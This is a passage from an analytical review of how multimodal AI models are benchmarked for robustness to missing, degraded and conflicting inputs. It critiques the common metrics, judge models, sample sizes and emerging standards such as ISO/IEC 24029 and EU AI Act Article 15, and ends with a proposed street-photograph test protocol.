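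Missing sound is the clearest gap, because Phantom-0 has no counterpart for recordings. The closest tests are MMA-Bench's silent clips and the muted accident videos of Wen and colleagues, but a silent sound track is still an input, unlike a recording that failed to upload. Damaged sound is covered only slightly better, since the speech part of MMCBench mostly tests dedicated speech recognisers. Jiang and colleagues list 12 datasets for deliberate attacks. Only two include sound, and both concern faked recordings, not questions about what a recording contains.

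Few datasets besides DAVE and the shifted accident videos test sound that occurs at the wrong moment. Tests of contradictions between text and sound are also rare. MMA-Bench includes false captions, and Mukherjee and colleagues cite MCR-Bench, a dedicated test on which audio models often disregarded clear sounds when a text contradicted them.

The C3PO paper compares 14 benchmarks, of which only four include deliberate contradictions: CMM, DAVE, MMA-Bench and C3PO itself. The list leaves out AVHBench, so it slightly overstates how rare such benchmarks are. C3PO is also narrower than its four modalities suggest, because it uses text almost only to ask the question, and the conflicting evidence is in the sound, image and video.

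Few datasets combine conditions, for example by putting a false caption under a blurred photograph. Barua et al. and Pan et al. did so to study how models weigh evidence, but combined faults are probably also fairly common in ordinary uploads. Surveys also tend to treat the conditions separately. *A Comprehensive Survey of Evaluating Multimodal Foundation Models*, for example, places input corruption under safety and the matching of modalities under basic abilities.

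The results are also becoming outdated. Even GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have successors, and the published MMMC and MMCBench results come from models several generations older than these.

### What each metric leaves out

Each of the common metrics can give a good score to a model that few people would call robust.

| Metric | What produces a good score | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
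| Accuracy lost | As many right answers on damaged inputs as on clean ones | Answers that change in both directions; low accuracy from the start |
| Self-consistency | Similar outputs for clean and damaged inputs | Whether either output is right |
| Render-equivalence rate (RER) | The same answer in every form | Whether the shared answer is right |
| Cross-modality failure rate (CFR) | Solving a question in every form once it is solved in one | Questions the model never solves |
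| Max modal coverage (MMC) | One right answer in any form | Lucky guesses; failures in the other forms |
| Mirage rate | Doubt, or a mention of the missing image | Usefulness when the image is there |
| Mirage score | A large gain from images relative to the total | The level of guessing; willingness to decline |
| Hallucination rate on false premises | Rejecting the false detail | Needless objections to true details |
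| Text preference ratio | Near 50%, if the aim is balance | Answers that match neither source; which source was right |
| Image-over-text gap | Near zero | How often the model follows either source |

Wrong answers that match across forms inflate the RER, and not only for very weak models. InternVL3-14B gave the same answer in all three forms to 81.7% of REST's MMLU questions. Its MMC and CFR imply that it was right in all three forms on 74.0%, so it gave the same wrong answer three times on nearly 8% of the questions. GPT-5-mini did so on about 5%.

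A mirage score of 50% can describe two quite different results. Suppose each question has four options. A model that scores 50% with images and 25% without them has a mirage score of 50%, but 25% is what pure guessing gives, so the text alone was no help. A model that scores 90% and 45% has the same mirage score, and here the text is worth 20 points more than guessing. Subtracting the level of guessing, g, from both accuracies separates the two cases:

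corrected score = (accuracy without images − g) ÷ (accuracy with images − g) × 100%

This gives 0% for the first model and 31% (20 ÷ 65) for the second. In real results, the correction lowers GPT-5.1's score on MMMU-Pro from 63% to 45% and Gemini 3 Pro's score on MicroVQA from 47% to 25%.

The problem is worst on VQA-RAD because its 430 test questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing alone gives 50%. Asadi and colleagues attribute the high mirage scores on medical benchmarks partly to how much medicine depends on statistics. VQA-RAD's two-option format probably contributes too.

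The image-over-text gap does not show how often a model follows false passages. Suppose a model receives one false passage at a time and follows it 2% of the time when it is an image and 1% when it is text. Its gap is (2 − 1) ÷ (2 + 1) × 100, or 33. A model that follows false images 80% of the time and false text 40% also has a gap of 33, although false passages mislead it 40 times as often.

Lee and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. When models received two false passages from ConflictQA, with the text before the image, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and InternVL3-38B both had gaps of about 85. But the raw difference between how often they followed the image and how often they followed the text was 28 points for Claude and 72 for InternVL3. Together, these figures imply that Claude followed the image on about 30% of questions and the text on about 3%, while InternVL3 followed the image on about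 79% and the text on about 6%. Claude was much harder to mislead, though some of its remaining answers may have varied between the three attempts.

### Rank changes between REST and REST+

Van Sprang and colleagues ran the same 15 models on both of their tests, so differences between research teams can't explain why the rankings disagree. The table shows the RER of six models, with each model's rank among the 15 in brackets.

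| Model | REST | REST, MMLU questions only | REST+, correctly read images | REST+, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% (1) | 85.8% (1) | 67.6% (3) | 64.8% (3) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% (2) | 84.5% (2) | 65.7% (4) | 45.8% (9) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7% (3) | 83.3% (3) | 69.4% (2) | 65.5% (2) |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4% (4) | 81.7% (4) | 72.1% (1) | 69.3% (1) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.8% (5) | 69.8% (9) | 53.2% (9) | 49.9% (7) |
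| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3% (9) | 74.9% (6) | 63.8% (5) | 62.7% (4) |

On correctly read images, InternVL3-14B rises from fourth to first in the ranking, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rises from ninth to fifth, and Gemma 3 12B drops from fifth to ninth.

The choice of questions explains most of the change in rank between REST and REST+ for Gemini and Gemma. REST averages its four sets equally, so the 150 equation problems count as much as all the MMLU questions combined. Gemini gave matching answers to only 13.3% of the equations and 41.4% of the arithmetic problems. REST+ includes neither set. On REST's MMLU questions alone, Gemini was already sixth and Gemma ninth.

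InternVL3's rise needs another explanation, since it was fourth on the MMLU questions too. REST prints everything in one font at high resolution, while REST+ adds other fonts and lower resolutions, and a different answer to just one version makes a model inconsistent on that question. GPT-5-mini was still slightly more consistent than InternVL3 at the two higher resolutions, but it was less consistent at the lowest (75.1% against 78.4%) and in Courier New (76.4% against 80.4%). InternVL3 turns a question into about 1,600 visual tokens at any resolution, which may help, although Qwen2.5-VL-32B was also fairly stable while its token count fell from about 1,000 to 100.

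REST and REST+ scores aren't comparable, because REST requires agreement across three versions and REST+ across up to 11. If a model had an independent 97% chance of giving its usual answer to each version, all three would match 91% of the time and all 11 only 72%. Real errors aren't independent, but the example shows how scores could fall this far without the model handling any one version worse.

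Claude Haiku 4.5 ranks fourth for consistency when the images it misreads are excluded and ninth when they are included. This filter seems to remove single images rather than whole questions, because every model's accuracy on the typed questions is the same with and without it. A model that misreads many images therefore has fewer versions of each question to answer consistently. Haiku failed to transcribe 43% of the lowest-resolution images perfectly, so the filter probably makes it look more consistent than it is.

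The same team's chess questions give a third ranking. Of the six models tested on them, GPT-5-mini was the most consistent, at 77.5%, and InternVL3-14B was the least, at 58.5%. InternVL3-14B ranked first on REST+, but it answered fewer of the typed questions correctly than GPT-5-mini did (82.1% compared with 89.4%).

### Models that write, select and mark questions

Gemini 3 Pro wrote C3PO's questions, and four other Gemini models took the top four places. Mukherjee and colleagues tested no commercial models other than Gemini, so the results can't separate real ability from any unfair advantage of answering questions written by a related model. However, being a Gemini model isn't enough for a high score, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 23.1%, below the open Qwen2.5-Omni-7B at 27.8%.

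C3PO also relies on the Qwen family. A Qwen3 model filtered the questions, and Qwen3-Omni grades every answer that doesn't exactly match the reference, including its own answers. If it misinterprets a recording when answering, it may make the same error when grading. Giving it the reference answer limits this risk, and Mukherjee and colleagues ran extra checks on its grading decisions.

Benchmarks often test a model that was also used to build or score them. GPT-5 is the judge for Phantom-0, which tests GPT-5 models among others. Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Omni to select the clips for MMA-Bench and also included it among the models they tested. MMMC's two judges disagree, so a small difference between two models could depend on the choice of judge.

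### Strict and loose answer matching

Scoring answers by automatic matching requires no AI judge, but the matching rules can create or hide errors. Sudheer and colleagues ran InternVideo2, a video model, on 6,408 items from AVHBench. They report that it broke the yes-or-no format on 1,108 of them (17.3%), which they attribute to conflicting inputs.

A simpler explanation is that InternVideo2 may have followed the yes-or-no format almost every time. AVHBench has 5,302 yes-or-no questions, and the results table lists exactly 5,302 scored answers for InternVideo2. The other 1,106 items are presumably the captioning tasks, where "yes" or "no" would be a wrong answer.

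Sudheer and colleagues also report that its accuracy fell from 60.1% on the full dataset to 27.8% on clips with conflicts. Their table gives 52.3% for the full dataset, which would make the drop 24.5 points instead of 32.3. Because 92% of the right answers on the conflict clips were "no", a model that always said "no" would score 92%, and one that ignored the clips and said "yes" 76% of the time would score 27.8%. A score far below 50% therefore doesn't prove that the contradictions misled the model. Sudheer and colleagues warn about this problem and use the full dataset for their main comparison.

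In REST, a reply in the wrong format counts as a wrong answer. Replies also have a limit of 1,024 tokens, or 2,048 for the equations, so a model that writes out long working may reach the limit before it answers.

Lee and colleagues use a looser rule, under which an answer matches if it contains the expected words or is contained in them. Suppose a passage gives 1931 as the year a tram line opened, and the model replies, "The passage says 1931, but the line opened in 1913." This rule would count the reply as following the passage because it contains 1931. When sources conflict, the best response is often to report what both say. The metric can't identify this response. For example, if a typed timetable and a photographed notice disagree, a reply that correctly reports both times would match both sources.

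### Prompt wording and leaked questions

DeepSeek-OCR, a model built to read text in images, transcribed all of REST's equations perfectly with its developers' own short prompt. With the longer prompt that van Sprang and colleagues gave every model, it transcribed none of them perfectly. Scores from a shared prompt can therefore measure how well the prompt suits each model.

Smaller choices in test setup can also affect scores. Swapping the typed and image parts of REST's mixed questions lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the school science questions from 87.0% to 81.3% but raised GPT-5-mini's from 92.7% to 93.9%. Asadi and colleagues set GPT-5's reasoning level to high with images and medium without them, because at the high level it sometimes never finished. They found no significant effect from this difference on the datasets they checked, but ideally only the image would change.

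Leaked questions are harder to detect. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when it was given no images. They infer that models have learned patterns from the benchmarks' public data, possibly including leaked test questions. Their main prompts also name the benchmark, so part of each score without images may come from naming it. That would still be a weakness of the benchmark, but it wouldn't mean that the questions give away their answers.

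VQA-RAD comes from MedPix, a free online collection of medical cases, so models may well have been trained on the same cases. Writing new questions avoids this problem only temporarily. Van Sprang and colleagues could guarantee that no model had been trained on their 150 equation problems, but they have since published the data, so later models may have been.

### Small samples and missing error bars

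C3PO has only 47 questions at its third level of difficulty that require a model to combine evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 24 of them correctly and Gemini 3 Flash 22. The 95% margin of error on each score is about 14 percentage points, so the scores don't show which model is better. Mukherjee and colleagues averaged three runs for the open models but ran the commercial models only once, so they could not measure how much the commercial models' scores vary between runs.

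The size of C3PO is uncertain. The paper gives 3,404 samples in some places and 3,342 in others, and the totals listed for its four levels add up to 4,113. The counts for the groups of questions add up to 3,342, so the scores are probably based on that number.

Lee and colleagues kept only the pairs of conflicting ConflictQA passages on which a model's beliefs were stable. This left 972 pairs for GPT-5.4 but only 135 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model on which they tried their repairs. They report the gaps without error bars.

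REST+ is larger, with 1,085 questions, and each of the top scores has a margin of error of nearly three points. InternVL3-14B leads Qwen2.5-VL-32B by 2.7 points. A paired comparison could be more precise because both models answered the same questions, but the published scores alone are not enough to show which model is more consistent.

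## The lack of a standard robustness test

A standard test specifies the inputs, the type and severity of damage, the prompts, the scoring and the format of the results, and a recognised body maintains it. For the photograph of the tram outside the bakery, it would specify how much to blur the picture, how to word the question, whether "streetcar" counts as correct, and how to score a model that declines to answer. Two laboratories that ran the test on the same model should get the same score, apart from chance variation.

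MMMU-Pro is a popular benchmark but not a standard one, because research teams don't have to use the same setup. Asadi and colleagues reported accuracy on all 1,730 questions, while Saxena and colleagues reported it on a sample of 532.

MLPerf Inference, a set of tests from the AI testing consortium MLCommons, is much closer to a standard. It compares how well computing systems run AI models. For version 6.0, MLCommons chose one vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Instruct, and one dataset, a product catalogue from the shopping company Shopify. Because both are fixed, differences in the results come from the computing systems. But MLPerf doesn't test whether the model still answers correctly when given a bad photograph. As of December 2026, no test of missing, degraded and conflicting inputs appears to have all the features of a standard.

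### Shared evaluation suites

*VHELM* (2024) argues that evaluation methods vary too much between studies for fair comparison, so it runs 22 vision-language models through one suite of tests, with the same procedure and automatic scoring. Robustness is one of several aspects it measures, and no model did best on all of them. However, a single score for robustness can't show whether a model copes with a blurred photograph but invents the contents of a missing one.

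*AHELM* (2025) similarly evaluates models that take sound and text, and covers ten aspects. Its developers also tested a speech recogniser paired with a language model, to find weak spots in the datasets. If that pair does well, the questions can be answered from the words in a recording without the sound itself, so the comparison works much like a blind baseline. The developers plan to keep adding models and test material. But VHELM pairs text with images and AHELM pairs text with sound, so neither is built to test how a model handles conflicts between image and sound, such as a tram on screen with a dog barking on the soundtrack.

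AILuminate, also from MLCommons, has more of the features of a standard, including 12 hazard categories, a shared set of grading models and public grades. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025) call it the first comprehensive industry-standard benchmark of the risk and reliability of AI products. The main benchmark uses only text, but MLCommons has a draft extension on deliberate attacks that also includes images. The extension measures how far a model's safety falls from its normal level under attack, much as a robustness test can measure lost accuracy. But it counts only unsafe replies, so calling the tram a bus would not lower a model's score.

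MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) describes another extension, with more than 7,000 text-and-image prompts from four places and a first release planned for summer 2026. In one example, a user photographs a bottle of coloured liquid containing herbs and asks, "can I drink this". The right answer depends on whether the bottle holds cleaning fluid or a local drink. Questions like this would test robustness to missing and degraded inputs very well, because a model that says yes without a usable photograph could do real harm. But MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* states that the extension is meant instead to find hazards that arise when text and images combine and to judge the replies by local norms.

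Developers also publish their own results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, compares it with an earlier Claude model on inventing missing context. This comparison is useful for tracking Anthropic's progress but not for choosing between Claude and Gemini.

### International standards

Standards bodies mostly write procedures rather than datasets. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. The first part (2021) gives an overview of existing methods. The second, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods for proving that a network has a given robustness property. A third part covers statistical methods and is the closest to the experiments on multimodal models. According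 to ISO's stage dates, voting on its draft closed in April 2026, and ISO still listed it as under development in June.

Under the draft that ISO (2025) circulated for comment, an organisation first defines the domain in which it will use a system. It then lists the perturbations it expects (the draft names noise, adversarial examples and shifts in the data), decides how much loss of performance it will accept, and measures that loss. For example, a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany should handle a cheap microphone as part of its domain, but Austrian German is outside that domain.

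Several of these rules would improve the published experiments. The organisation must test perturbations separately where it can and also in meaningful combinations, which few multimodal datasets do. For paired data, the draft recommends minimal pairs, such as the same tram photograph with and without blur. It also allows a system to achieve robustness by handing control to a person when it detects a bad input, so the reply "there is no photograph here" could count as a success.

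The draft doesn't specify which conditions to test or how severe they should be. It would cover a missing photograph or a false caption only if the organisation put them on its own list. Two companies could therefore follow the procedure faithfully and publish results that nobody can compare.

A pass mark based on the drop in performance can also favour the less accurate model. Suppose a system passes if its score falls by less than five percentage points. In Qiu and colleagues' corruption test, LLaVA-1.5 fell from 66.6% to 62.7% and would pass, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 79.7% to 73.2% and would fail, even though it scored over ten points higher than LLaVA-1.5 on the damaged images. A separate accuracy requirement could catch this problem.

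In the United States, the standards agency NIST runs a programme that develops metrics and methods for robustness in areas including language, vision and robotics. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) mentions this programme and NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk as partial models for Europe, but notes that the programme has no central repository of methods. Voluntary guidance also can't make companies report the same conditions.

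### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European law may create more pressure for a shared test. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including some in healthcare, education and employment, to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". Their developers must also take measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. A failed upload could plausibly count as a fault, and a caption that contradicts a photograph as an inconsistency, but the article doesn't specify a test for either.

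Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires them to state there the level of robustness for which they tested it. But neither article fixes the test conditions, so if one developer reported results for blurred scans and another for noisy ones, a hospital couldn't compare them. Article 15 also requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to connect the law's terms with those of machine learning research, partly to help develop these benchmarks and methods.

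These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the supporting standards and the national authorities were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by existing product law, such as medical devices.

The standards are still being drafted. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, agreed in October 2025 to speed up the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target. At that time, DIN, the German standards institute, listed accuracy and robustness as one planned document. CEN-CENELEC now has a separate part for accuracy, and robustness has become Part 5 of DIN's *AI trustworthiness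 framework*, a project that began on 4 August 2026 and is very unlikely to be finished by the end of the year.

Adversarial examples fall under another draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, which went out for comment in May 2026 and is planned for publication in January 2027. CEN-CENELEC describes it as a cybersecurity standard, so an attacker's changes to the tram photograph may come under a different document from rain on the camera lens, although a user would see the same wrong answer.

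After publication, the European Commission reviews each standard and, if it accepts it, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Only then is a company that follows the standard legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. In the meantime, Spain's AI agency, AESIA, offers a non-binding guide.

Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the main standards, and none of their titles concerns combined modalities. One draft covers evaluating computer vision and another language processing, but both could easily omit a conflict between a caption and a photograph. The list also includes ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI that is still in development.

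### The argument for a shared test

The case for a standard has three premises:

1. People can't compare the robustness scores that researchers now publish.
2. Buyers and regulators need to compare them.
3. A shared test would produce scores that they can compare.
4. So a recognised body should maintain one.

Robustness scores from different studies are hard to compare. Kumar and Mishra blame the lack of standard definitions for much of this difficulty in studies of language models, and multimodal models give researchers more choices to disagree about. Qwen2.5-Omni's scores for judging whether sound matches picture differed by nearly 29 points between two studies, more than most of the gaps between models. Comparisons within one study are usually more reliable, but they cover only the models its researchers chose.

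KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate, an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs* includes the complaint that companies using AI "have no standardized way of evaluating" it, but the article covers a product meant to solve that problem, so the complaint is weak evidence of demand. Some buyers need a standard test more than others. A large company can test several models on its own photographs, which is more informative than any general benchmark, but a small clinic probably can't. Regulators have a stronger need, because Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of robustness and someone has to decide what that is.

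The third premise needs the most care, because scores can be comparable without being useful. For example, models described missing images much more often when the prompt told them to rely on the visual evidence than when it didn't. A standard that used only one of these wordings would allow a fair ranking but represent only some real uses, so a good standard would need several wordings.

### Training on the test, different uses and disputed answers

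Developers can train on a fixed test, which could make a model look more robust than it is. After Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni on clips built like those in the benchmark, it was far better at naming swapped sounds, but false captions still easily misled it. The model would have looked nearly fixed on a test with swapped sounds and no false captions. Keeping the questions private helps, but the text-only chest X-ray model did well on a private test by learning patterns that the private and public questions shared.

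Using new photographs in each round would help more, especially if each round also included an unannounced kind of damage or conflict. Scores from different rounds would then no longer be strictly comparable, but rerunning a few older models each time would show how much harder or easier the test had become.

A deeper objection is that robustness depends on the use. Tamponi and colleagues distinguish what should stay stable from what it should be stable against. They compare two studies of medical image classifiers, both based on the same general kind of neural network. One team tested a kidney cancer classifier against six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. The other trained a tuberculosis classifier on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. If the teams had swapped tests, each would have missed the danger it was worried about.

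This is a good argument against a single pass mark, but a weaker one against shared measurement. If a test reports each condition separately, the makers of an app for blind users can give most weight to blur and failed uploads, and an insurer can look first at altered photographs. Each can set its own threshold, as the ISO draft intends, using figures that are comparable across models.

Some needs would still not be covered, because street photographs cannot test whether a model copes with a change of CT scanner. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared terms and principles, with more specific ones for each field. They also propose a repository of methods that its maintainers would update between revisions of the standards, because benchmarks can go out of date within months. The repository seems to be the most important part of the proposal, given how long the European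 drafts have taken.

The last objection is that the right response to conflicting inputs depends on the task. Test designers can avoid much of this difficulty by asking specifically about the photograph or the caption. When a question names neither source and nothing indicates which is reliable, they can give credit for reporting the disagreement.

Harder cases need people who know the field, and even they may disagree. Doctors, for example, may differ on when a scan should outweigh a patient's notes. MLCommons has a similar problem with cultural questions, such as whether to give a Chinese colleague a clock as a retirement present. This can cause offence because "giving a clock" sounds like "attending a funeral" in Chinese. MLCommons lets regional partners decide what a good answer is within a shared framework. A panel of experts could do the same for cases with conflicting evidence, and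 the test could leave out those on which the panel doesn't agree.

### A minimal protocol for the street photograph

The protocol below is inferred from the published findings, and no standards body has adopted it. It uses the street scene, which has a photograph, a caption and ten seconds of sound. Unless the table lists another input, the model receives only the photograph and the typed question "What vehicle is outside the bakery?"

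| Condition | Versions | Answers per scene | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Photograph alone; caption alone; sound alone; all three; nothing, with a request to guess | 5 | "A tram" (the guess measures what the question gives away) |
| Missing input | No attachment; a black rectangle; an unrelated photograph; the street photograph with a silent track and the question "What do you hear?" | 4 | That the evidence isn't there |
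| Degraded input | Blur, noise and compression, each at three strengths; one adversarial perturbation; random noise of the same size | 11 | "A tram" while people can still recognise it, and doubt after that |
| Same content in another form | The question in other words; spoken; printed in an image | 3 | "A tram" |
| Conflicting text | A caption that says "bus", before or after the photograph, with a question about the photograph, the caption or simply the vehicle | 6 | "A tram", "a bus", and a report of the disagreement |
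| Conflicting sound | Barking in place of the bell, with questions about what the model sees and hears | 2 | "A tram" and "a dog" |

That makes 31 answers per scene, or 25 for a model that doesn't accept sound. A thousand scenes would need 31,000 answers, about half the number of questions in XModBench. Asking each question three times, to measure how much a model's answers to the same question vary, would bring the total to 93,000.

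Each part addresses a problem in earlier work. The single-source runs measure how well a model can use the photograph and the caption separately, because a preference for one is hard to interpret without that information. Three strengths of damage are needed because the mildest glass blur did more harm than stronger settings. Comparing an attack with random noise shows how much of the attack's effect comes from choosing the change deliberately. The reworded question shows how much a model's answer changes when the modality stays the same. Testing both orders of caption and photograph would expose models that mostly follow whichever comes last.

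The scenes must also vary. If most of them showed trams, a model that always said "tram" would look robust. The test should therefore include similar numbers of each vehicle, and some photographs of buses should have the false caption "tram". People should check the damaged photographs and mark the point at which they can no longer identify the vehicle. The attack would have to use a public encoder, since the developers of commercial models keep theirs secret, and a model that resisted it might still fail against a stronger attack.

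The results should give the share of right answers, wrong answers and refusals for every condition, along with the chance level. For damaged and reformatted inputs, they should count answers that changed from right to wrong separately from those that changed from wrong to right. For conflicts, they should give the share of replies that followed the photograph, followed the caption or reported both, separately for each order. With 1,000 scenes, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The results should also state the exact model version, prompts, length limits and grading method. Ideally, two graders from different developers would score the answers, and people would check a sample.

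A single overall score would hide important differences between models. Suppose one model identifies 95% of the vehicles in clear photographs and flags 55% of the cases where the photograph is missing, while another scores 70% and 80% on the same two measures. Both average 75%, but the first invents a vehicle or guesses in almost half the missing cases, and the second fails on 30% of the clear photographs.

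Still photographs can't test how models handle mistimed sound, so testing omni-modal models would need an extra set of videos with shifted soundtracks. The protocol also leaves out long documents and conversations, where a contradiction may appear many pages or turns after the information it contradicts.

MLCommons could plausibly maintain the test, since it already runs versioned tests with shared grading and has begun working with images. A European or ISO standard could then set the procedure and leave the photographs to a body that can replace them faster. But Google and Microsoft are among MLCommons' partners in the text-and-image work, and Google's models would be tested. Someone without a model in the comparison should therefore choose the test photographs and keep them private until each round ends.
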